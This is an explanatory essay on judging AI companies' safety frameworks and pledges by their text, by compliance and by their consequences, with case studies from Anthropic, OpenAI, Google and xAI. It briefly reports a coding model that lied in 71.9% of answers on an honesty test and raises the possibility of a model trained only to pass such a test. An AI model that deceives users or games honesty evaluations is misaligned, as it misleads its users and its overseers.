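# How to judge AI companies' governance reforms and safety pledges by their effects

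## What AI companies promise and what counts as an effect

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, write most of the safety rules they work under. AI safety laws are few and recent. Since 2023 these companies have changed their boards and legal structures, signed joint pledges at governments' invitation, and published policies for testing their models for dangerous abilities. Lawmakers, investors, customers and prospective employees have to decide how much these measures matter.

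People judging a pledge usually have to decide before the evidence exists. On 29 September 2026 executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits. That afternoon Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported that its scope and enforcement were still unclear because the details had not been released. The next morning Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and had just signed, had called the Accord only "a start". Either man may turn out to be right, depending on later events, such as whether an auditor finds a fault and the company holds back the model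 until its engineers have fixed it.

One way to judge an AI company's announcement is to read its stated aims and check later whether the company kept its word. Another is to examine what the announcement caused, including among people who made no commitment themselves. Both approaches require defining some terms.

### Who decides, and what they promise

A *governance reform* is a change in who controls an AI company or how its decisions are checked. Some reforms change the company's legal form. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. It also has a *Long-Term Benefit Trust*, whose trustees can elect part of its board. OpenAI kept a nonprofit in control when it restructured its business in 2025. A more modest reform is to add a safety committee to the existing board. Governance reforms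 don't specify what the company will do, so they matter only if they eventually lead to a decision the company wouldn't otherwise have made.

A *safety commitment*, or *pledge*, is a public statement by an AI company that it will take certain actions for safety's sake, or refrain from them. Sometimes several companies sign one text, usually with a government as host. The most detailed pledges, though, come from single companies in the form of a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from the company's most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic (2023) was the first to publish one, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), which it replaced with a much-changed version 3.0 in February 2026. The main dates are these:

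- 21 July 2023: seven US companies make eight voluntary commitments at the White House.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic's first RSP takes effect.
- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit.
- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The joint texts differ in how much an outsider can check. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the 2023 commitments as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They are mostly promises of activity. The companies would invest in cybersecurity, share information, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They would also test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, but no test result would have obliged them to stop.

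The companies went further in Seoul. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and publish a framework for staying below them. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But their approaches "may evolve", provided that they explain the changes in public.

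The 2026 Accord includes a governance reform. Its signatories agreed to oversight by an independent board committee and to outside audits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### The if-then form

A framework has to deal with dangers that do not exist yet. The usual solution is an if-then commitment, in which the company promises to put a stated protection in place if a model turns out to have a stated ability.

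Suppose a company gives fifty biology undergraduates its new model and fifty others only a search engine, then tests both groups on growing and handling a dangerous virus. The company promises that if the students with the model score at least twice as high, it will not release the model until filters on questions and answers stop 99 of every 100 attempts by hired attackers to get such help. The doubled score is the *capability threshold*, the level of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards, and the filters are the safeguard. Suppose the pledge also lets the company release the model without the filters if a competitor has already released an equally able one. This is an *escape clause*, wording that lets a company relax a pledge under stated conditions, usually when rivals do not match it. One less careful competitor could then free the company from its promise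 to use the filters.

Real thresholds are rarely so precise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the companies' definitions. Under the RSP then in force, Anthropic set one threshold at a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's nearest equivalent was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind used "uplift" to actors with low to medium resources, measured against a baseline without generative AI. None of these definitions includes a number, and each company judges whether its own model has crossed the threshold.

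Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide and to determine afterwards whether it kept its promise. METR's tally, also of twelve frameworks, is consistent with this. Nine have capability thresholds, eight state conditions under which the company would halt development, and all twelve provide for their own revision.

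Anthropic's first RSP was fairly blunt about halting. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, with stricter safeguards at each level. It committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to meet the safeguards for their level. But it had defined only the levels up to ASL-3. It promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so part of the commitment had no content yet.

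### From aim to risk

A framework rests on a *theory of change*, the chain of steps by which its makers expect an action to produce its intended result. For example, a company may expect its engineers to build a safeguard sooner if a launch cannot go ahead without it. Reforms and pledges of every type can go through the same six links in this chain, and what an outsider can see varies a lot from link to link.

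| Link | What an outsider can see | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Announcements, interviews, the company's account of what it hopes to cause | The same day |
| Written text | Thresholds, safeguards, escape clauses, changes from the last version | As soon as the company publishes it |
| Adoption | Signatures, effective dates, new officers and committees, the frameworks that signatories promised | Days to a year or more |
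| The company's own conduct | Test reports, new filters, delayed releases; very little of its security work or board discussions | Months to years |
| Response of others | Rivals' policies, bills, contracts, investments, resignations | Months to years |
| Change in risk | Incidents and experiments, as indirect signs | Years, possibly never |

The written text of a policy is the easy part to check. Anthropic posts dated versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), most with the changes marked, so a reader can spot an altered sentence within hours. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026.

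Adoption takes longer to establish. The Seoul signatories were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The original list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) has sixteen names, and only ten of them appear among the companies with published frameworks that METR counted in December 2025. (The other two on METR's list, Magic and NVIDIA, were not among the sixteen.)

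A company's conduct under pressure takes even longer to observe, because the pressure has to arise first. Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 safeguards into its policy in September 2023 and first activated them in May 2025. During those twenty months, an observer could check whether the company ran its tests and took its routine precautions, but could not know how it would behave with a model near the threshold.

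Even then, outsiders can't see some of what companies do. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by independent experts backed by some 30 governments, cites a study of how companies fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments. The companies did best on measures such as watermarks for AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the files that hold a trained model. But companies have the most reason to keep their security measures private, so part of that gap may exist because the researchers couldn't see everything the companies had done.

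The links need not occur in order, because rivals and lawmakers can react to a policy before the company that wrote it has acted on it. In its post introducing version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first RSP. Anthropic did not activate ASL-3 until long after that.

In the same post, Anthropic took the unusual step of stating its theory of change for the RSP and then grading it. It had expected the policy to work in four ways. Inside Anthropic, the policy would make safeguards a requirement for a launch. Outside, it would start a *race to the top*, in which one company's safety practices push its rivals to adopt similar ones. Crossing a threshold would produce evidence to help persuade other companies and governments that a danger was real. And by the time the needed safeguards were too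 demanding for one company, governments would be ready to help coordinate them. Anthropic judged that the first two had largely worked and that the other two mostly had not. Its assessment of its own policy deserves some suspicion, but the post lets readers examine each route separately.

Three of the four routes depend on other people. A *downstream effect* is a change that a reform or pledge causes in the conduct of the company, its rivals, lawmakers, investors, customers or staff. When a company's pledge changes the behaviour of companies that did not make it, the effect is a *spillover*. In statements that the UK government collected on the day of the Seoul commitments, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up shared standards, help the public judge individual companies and inform policy. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI,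 expected them to help lay a foundation for domestic regulation. Both forecasts could prove right or wrong whether or not every signatory kept its promises.

The last link matters most and has the least evidence. Anthropic aimed its first RSP at catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A year without such an event is to be expected if the policy works, but quite possibly also if there were no policy.

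### When a change counts as an effect

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the reform or pledge. Anthropic built filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and says that the RSP spurred the work. If Anthropic would have built the same filters by the same date anyway for fear of lawsuits, the RSP did not cause them.

*Attribution* means showing that the reform or pledge, and not something else, caused an observed change. This is difficult for the similar frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because the RSP was not the only thing that could have prompted them. In the document itself, Anthropic credits the idea to work by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now called METR), and mentions policy proposals then emerging in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Both rivals had also signed the White House commitments two months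 before the RSP appeared. The order of publication doesn't show whether they were following Anthropic or all three companies were responding to the same people and political circumstances.

An effect can also fail to occur because the steps that should lead to it are disconnected inside the company, which organisational researchers call *decoupling*. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the usual understanding of decoupling was too narrow. The term usually referred to a gap between policy and practice, as when a framework prescribes a full round of tests before every release and managers ship a model after half of them. They added a gap between practice and goal, as when staff run every test on schedule but the tests cannot detect the danger.

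An auditor with access to the records can catch skipped tests. Useless tests are harder to catch, particularly in a field like frontier AI, where outsiders struggle to see what companies do, link it to results, or measure the results at all. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) found few outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks. It attributes this partly to scarce public information and a lack of standardised external audits.

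Better access would not solve everything, as Anthropic's experience with biological risk suggests. By early 2026 its models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, so by its own account it followed its policy. However, tests that could not establish the size of the danger also could not measure how much the safeguards reduced the chance of an attack.

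## Judging companies by what they wrote and whether they did it

One way to judge an AI company is to grade how much its public safety framework commits it to do, then check whether the company did it.

This approach is quick and can give early warning. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Anyone who compared the two texts in August could see that xAI had dropped limits its own model had already exceeded, and could object before the change hurt anyone.

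The approach is also hard to call unfair. Because people disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, a company can dismiss an outsider's opinion about how much testing is enough more easily than a standard it wrote itself. Someone who expects a catastrophe within five years and someone who finds the idea silly can still agree on whether a company published a test report it had promised.

Courts and regulators also need written commitments, because a judge can't fine a company for caring too little about safety. California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. And once one company has committed in writing to outside audits, its rivals will have trouble arguing that such audits are impractical.

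### Grading the text

Stelling and colleagues did their December 2025 study of twelve frameworks for the research group SaferAI. They adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework got 0% if it did not mention the matter, 50% if it covered it in decent detail but left important gaps, and 100% if its provision could hardly be better. Saying that the company "will" do something earned more than saying that it "may consider" it.

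One criterion is whether the company has described the most risk it will accept. Meta got 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it means to prevent in each area of risk. xAI got 50% because it put a figure on misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but set no limit for the risk of losing control of a model. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

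Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing the companies. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Some of those provisions come from companies with low overall scores. Naver, a South Korean company that scored 10% overall, got 90% for how precisely it specified when it would re-test its models.

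The room for copying is greatest in governance, where the best available provisions would add up to 75% and the median is 20%. Anthropic got 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25%, Amazon 21% and Google DeepMind 12%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may still be under development. If so, a low governance score is harder to excuse than a low score for risk analysis. (G42, an Emirati company, came second on governance with 38%. SaferAI had helped write its framework, and disclosed this.)

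The researchers describe five patterns across the frameworks:

- Most companies fall far short of what their rivals have shown to be feasible.
- Some companies have weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Where a company publishes no change log, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible update from a retreat.
- Nearly all the frameworks lack the same basic parts. Companies do not commit to looking for unknown kinds of risk, barely define how much risk they would tolerate, and offer mostly research plans against loss of control.
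- Companies keep their discretion for the decisions that matter most, such as pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final say. Several measure their own risk relative to what competitors are doing.
- Independent oversight is mostly missing. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies got nothing for internal audit.

Grading wording in this way reveals weaknesses that counting provisions misses. METR had counted the frameworks that state conditions for halting development, but when Stelling and colleagues graded how firm such policies were, no company scored above 50%. xAI, for instance, had written that it "may temporarily" shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". No company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

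However, the grades go out of date quickly. The highest score in the study went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, which is no longer in force. The researchers graded whether a provision was present and specific, but had no way to grade whether it was good. A company that sets a precise capability threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model can still score well.

### Scoring compliance

A well-written pledge is worth little if the company ignores it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far sixteen companies had kept the 2023 White House commitments. Eight companies had joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

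The White House had not specified what would count as keeping a commitment, so the researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the original text. They searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

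They disagreed on 117 of the 480, about a quarter. The paper calls the 75.6% agreement substantial, but two people guessing at random would agree on about half of such questions, and the researchers had designed these to be easy to decide. Much of the disagreement came from broadly worded commitments, such as a promise to work on "protecting children".

OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 54%, going by the abstract of the latest version, in the conference proceedings of October 2025. (Other versions of the abstract have 52% or 53%, and the results section of the latest version has 53.3%.)

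The indicator on insider threats shows how evidence becomes a score. An insider threat here is mainly an employee who might steal a model's weights. The companies had committed to a "robust insider threat detection program" that matched the protection of their most valuable trade secrets. To pass, a company needed public documents showing that it ran such a program for its models or AI services. The researchers decided as follows:

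- Anthropic passed, because it had listed an insider-risk program among its security measures for ASL-2 models.
- OpenAI failed, because the researchers found no evidence of a program.
- Salesforce failed even though it sells insider-threat detection to its customers. Nothing showed that it protected its own AI systems in the same way.
- Palantir passed by default, because as far as the researchers knew it did not develop frontier models.

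A pass is worth one of the three points for model-weight security and one of the 30 points overall. Anthropic also passed on storing its weights securely, but it failed on restricting access to them because it had described its access controls without specifying that they covered the weights. It therefore scored two out of three, or 67%, and no company that develops frontier models scored higher. The researchers did not check whether Anthropic's program had ever caught anyone, and they could not check whether OpenAI had an undisclosed program.

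The companies scored worst on model-weight security, averaging 17% according to the abstract but 22.9% according to the results section. The difference seems to come from how Palantir was scored. The average is 17% if Palantir gets no points and 23% if it gets all three by default. Because the treatment of one company can change the average by a third, the exact figure deserves little weight, though it is low either way.

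### Grading the whole company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than companies' promises. Its Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read a file of evidence on each company, covering the period up to 3 June 2026. Five companies had also answered a survey. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator and gave the company a letter grade for every area. The institute averaged the grades but kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed on a C or were split between B and D.

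Anthropic got the top grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers keeping control of far more capable systems. The best grade in that area was a D+.

The indicators cover published frameworks as well as results on safety benchmarks, treatment of whistleblowers, military use and lobbying. The reviewers also complained that four companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause. Companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and for answering the institute's own survey. A company can therefore lose marks without having broken any promise, because it disagrees with the institute about what responsible conduct is.

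That matters because the institute takes part in the debate. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers grade against an absolute standard, so these views probably affect how low the grades are more than how the companies rank.

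Mistral objects to the order of the ranking, and told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own. Because Mistral releases its models' weights, business customers can decide how to adapt the models and build in the controls they need. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as the one on preventing users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, where a company that releases its weights is bound to do badly. It is a weaker answer to the institute's first recommendation, that Mistral publish a safety framework. Mistral promised one at the Seoul summit in 2024, and Stelling and colleagues list the company among the six signatories that had not delivered.

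The table shows these results for eight companies. The first two columns of scores come from Stelling and colleagues, the third from Wang and colleagues, and the last from the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | Framework text, overall | Framework text, governance | White House commitments | Company as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 83% | C |
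| Meta | 21% | 15% | 67% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 77% (as Google) | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 73% | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 67% | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | did not sign | F |
| Mistral | no framework | no framework | did not sign | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on every measure, which is some reason to think the assessors are detecting real differences between companies. The order of the other companies depends on what the assessors count. Meta is a point ahead of Google DeepMind on framework text because it made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind is well ahead on the other two measures. An investor who saw only one of these rankings could draw the wrong conclusion about which of the two companies is more careful.

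### When no outsider can settle the wording

In February 2026 critics accused OpenAI and Google of releasing models without following their own frameworks. The fullest account is Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such breaches. Gallagher writes as a critic but includes the companies' replies.

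OpenAI's case concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first the company had classified as "High" in cybersecurity capability. The critics said that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

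OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. But OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, examined the framework and concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

On 12 February, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations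 applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, and that for seven days people had used a frontier model for which Google was citing its predecessor's tests. This is plausible but unproven, since a model can also score better when it gets more time to reason. The test score may matter more to the dispute than which model Deep Think used, because a jump from 31% to 85% looks like a material increase in performance either way. If Google did run further evaluations, it may have kept to its framework, and the remaining complaint is that nobody outside the company could read them.

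Both cases lacked someone with the authority to decide. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which has three requirements: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can make the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. The public had a good deal of the information in OpenAI's case, since the awkward admission was in the company's own report, but less in Google's. Neither company had to defend its reading to anyone who could reject it and hold back the model. For contrast, Rost describes the US regulation of medical devices that use AI, where manufacturers have to report to a regulator that can order a recall.

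More exact wording would help, but only up to a point. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the rule did not apply because the model was for coding. A numerical limit can settle whether a score is too high, but somebody still has to decide which models the rule covers. The later Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49% of the time. That score could mean that xAI had made the model more honest, or only that it had trained the model until it just passed the test.

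### Where the scores mislead

Compliance scores count a lack of disclosure as a failure to comply. Only one of the eight White House commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored badly in their assessment. The problem is worst for security measures, which companies tend to keep private. Meta scored zero on model-weight security, but at the end of 2024 it was giving away the weights of its main models, so it only had unreleased weights to protect.

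The researchers have a reasonable defence. At least one company published evidence for each of the security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. Stelling and colleagues make a similar case for grading only published frameworks, since they chose criteria that they think companies should document publicly. A low score therefore gives outsiders a good reason not to trust a company's protections, but it is much weaker evidence that the protections don't exist.

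Easy promises raise the companies' scores. The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%. Fourteen of the sixteen got full marks, many of them because they did not make audio or image models. Every company passed the indicator on reporting what its model can do, which companies also do to advertise. They all passed the indicator on joining a forum for safety standards, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Seven also passed for sharing information about risks, most of them because they belonged to an industry association.

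Checking whether companies kept their promises can also rank the wrong company first. If one company promises ten difficult safeguards and delivers eight, while another promises two easy ones and delivers both, the second scores 100% and the first 80%. A company that promises nothing can't be marked down for breaking promises. Grading the text corrects for this, because a framework that promises little gets a low grade. But the assessor then has to decide what a company should promise, which brings back the arguments that using the company's own standard was supposed to avoid.

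Grading a company's text has the opposite weakness, because it assumes the company will do what it wrote. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's abilities and tests), although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues mention this but deducted no points for it, because they graded only the framework. Using both kinds of assessment covers some of the gaps. A reader can first identify what the company promised, then judge how demanding the promise was, and finally check whether the company kept it.

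A company may fully keep a demanding promise without changing anything, because it already worked that way. The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The early group had two more months to prepare, but both groups had over 15 months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If they are right, much of the score reflects what these companies were already like. They scored each company only once, so they can't test this against an earlier score. They recommend that companies report within six months what they did about each commitment, partly so that outsiders can learn whether signing made any difference.

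### What a pledge reveals about sincerity

When a company publishes a safety framework, people often infer that it probably cares about safety. The strength of that inference depends on how many companies that don't care would have published one too.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference. All the numbers in this example are invented. Imagine 200 AI companies, of which 100 are sincere, meaning that they would put safety first even at a serious cost, and 100 are not. Before seeing any evidence, an observer should put the chance that a given company is sincere at 50%. Now suppose that 90% of the sincere companies publish a framework, and so do 80% of the insincere ones, because it is cheap and looks good. That makes 90 sincere publishers and 80 insincere ones, so the chance that a company with a framework is sincere is

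$$P(\text{sincere}\mid\text{framework})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.8\times0.5}=\frac{90}{170}\approx 53\%.$$

The observer has learned almost nothing. Compare an act that costs real money, such as holding back a finished model for three months to fix a safety fault. Say that 40% of sincere companies would do this and 10% of insincere ones. That is 40 companies against 10, so the chance that a company which does it is sincere rises to

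$$P(\text{sincere}\mid\text{costly act})=\frac{0.4\times0.5}{0.4\times0.5+0.1\times0.5}=\frac{40}{50}=80\%.$$

In this example, delaying the model is much better evidence of sincerity than publishing a framework, even though most sincere companies don't delay. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates. Sincere companies are four times as likely as insincere ones to delay the model, but only 1.125 times as likely to publish a framework.

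With the same numbers, a missing framework is more informative than a published one. Only 10 sincere companies and 20 insincere ones fail to publish, so the chance that a company without a framework is sincere drops to 33%. By this reasoning, an observer should think only slightly better of the companies that kept their Seoul promise to publish, but lower their opinion of the six that did not by more. This holds only while publishing is voluntary, because if a law made every company publish a framework, having one would not distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones.

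Ten acts as uninformative as publishing the framework would together raise the chance that a company is sincere to about 76%, but only if doing one act made the others no more or less likely, both among sincere companies and among insincere ones. That is rarely the case. A company with a capable policy team can sign the joint pledge, join the industry forum and publish the model card, and all of this may reflect the team's quality more than the intentions of the people who control the company. The long scorecards have this problem too. In the White House study, joining a consortium earns a company as many points as running a program to catch insiders who steal model weights.

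The real percentages are unknown, and reasonable people will estimate them differently. Someone who thinks few insincere companies would bother with a detailed framework should treat one as stronger evidence of sincerity. The calculation also covers only sincerity, but a company's pledge can do good even if its executives didn't mean it. For example, a hospital might copy the pledge into its contract for an AI system and cancel when the company skips a test it promised to run.

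## Judging companies by the consequences they produce

A safety pledge is meant to make a disaster less likely. Someone who judges a pledge by its consequences asks whether it did, and cares about whether the company kept its word only to the extent that this affected the risk.

A company can do harm by keeping a safety pledge. If a careful company promises to stop training new models whenever its safeguards fall behind, and does stop, its customers and best engineers may leave for a less careful rival that made no such promise. A year later, that rival could have the most capable model in the world. In February 2026, Anthropic gave roughly this reason for dropping its own commitment to pause.

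A company can also do good with a promise that it later abandons. Anthropic built filters against chemical and biological weapons to comply with the RSP, and it kept them after dropping the pause commitment. Williams and Freund found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had not lowered any of its existing protections. Someone who checks only whether companies keep their promises would praise the imaginary company that stopped and mark Anthropic down, even though stopping made the world more dangerous and the filters may still be preventing an attack.

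Promises can also create bad incentives that a compliance check would miss. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's own reasons for changing the policy was that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

AI companies defend their policies by pointing to results, so outsiders who examine those results are using a standard that the companies chose.

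### Anthropic's review of its own policy

The clearest example is Anthropic's post grading its own theory of change for the RSP. For each of the four effects Anthropic had hoped for, the table gives the reasoning behind it and Anthropic's verdict.

| Hoped-for effect | How it should have worked | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on itself | Staff treat safeguards as a condition of training and launching models, so they build them faster | Worked: it built better filters to meet the ASL-3 standard |
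| Race to the top | Rivals introduce similar policies, which become industry standards or inform laws | Worked: OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the EU began to require frameworks |
| Consensus about risk | A model crosses a threshold, and Anthropic uses the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act | Mostly failed: tests could not settle whether models had crossed |
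| Government action at higher thresholds | Governments see the danger in time to help with safeguards that no company can manage alone | Failed so far: governments moved slowly, and policy shifted toward competitiveness and growth |

Anthropic wrote this review of itself, and it holds nearly all the evidence on the first effect. The review shows at most that the RSP made the company build the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic says it could implement at reasonable cost. For higher levels, Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching those levels.

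People usually find an admission of failure more credible than a boast, because admitting failure is damaging. These admissions damaged Anthropic less than usual, because the ambiguous thresholds and the political climate were two of its main reasons for loosening the policy. A company that wanted to loosen it anyway would have had good reason to stress them. The admissions could still be true, and anyone can check what governments did.

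The third effect failed because inconclusive tests gave Anthropic enough reason to take precautions itself, but only a weak case for asking competitors to take on the same burden. Other companies may run into the same problem.

### The race to the top and the race to build

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei defended Anthropic as a whole, not just its safety policy, by appealing to its consequences. He wrote that its founders believed the company could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it didn't exist.

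Amodei gives most attention to recruitment. When engineers with several job offers choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for, he asks them to explain their reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks people underestimate this process because it is decentralised and often implicit.

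This is plausible, since companies that lose good candidates have a reason to find out why. But Amodei calls the practice "X" and doesn't name a company that adopted it, so readers can't compare his account with any rival's record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite X whether or not they care about it, which would give a rival a false impression of how much X matters to recruits.

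Amodei also admits that the race to the top has a serious drawback. It works better for a leading company, which can pull the others harder, but being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz builds on this admission, arguing that Anthropic induces its rivals to race toward both safer practices and superintelligence. He thinks even the "top" is woefully inadequate, so the trade is a poor one. And Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

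Whether Anthropic makes the world safer depends on the size of two opposing effects. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 10% if Anthropic did not exist, and that its example reduces this by a fifth, to 8%. Anthropic may also speed up the field, leaving less time for safety research. If this raises the risk by a tenth, to 8.8%, the company has still done good. If it raises the risk by two-fifths, to 11.2%, the world would be safer without Anthropic. The effects cancel out at an increase of a quarter. Amodei and Mowshowitz could agree about every recruit and still disagree about whether the increase is larger or smaller than that.

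The same uncertainty applies to individual policies. Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to RSP 3.0 but became more positive on closer reading. They liked its regular public risk reports and published list of safety goals, but concluded on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog that its net value depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react. If rivals copy the reports and goals, the change may do more good than the pledge it replaced. But if they use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent, it may do harm even if Anthropic does everything it now says it will.

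### The charge that safety researchers sped AI up

Some critics accept Anthropic's standard but reach the opposite verdict, partly because they include what its founders did before the company existed. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes in *What just happened?* (2026) how researchers concerned about safety helped to advance the technology they feared. At OpenAI, Amodei led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips, arguing in part that safety research needed more capable models. He and several colleagues later left to found Anthropic.

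Anthropic warned in a 2023 statement of its views on safety that rapid progress could trigger races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. It also wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, to avoid accelerating progress. A month later, the press obtained an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. The critics argue that Amodei helped start the race at OpenAI and then joined it again at Anthropic, and that no safety work since has made up for the lost time.

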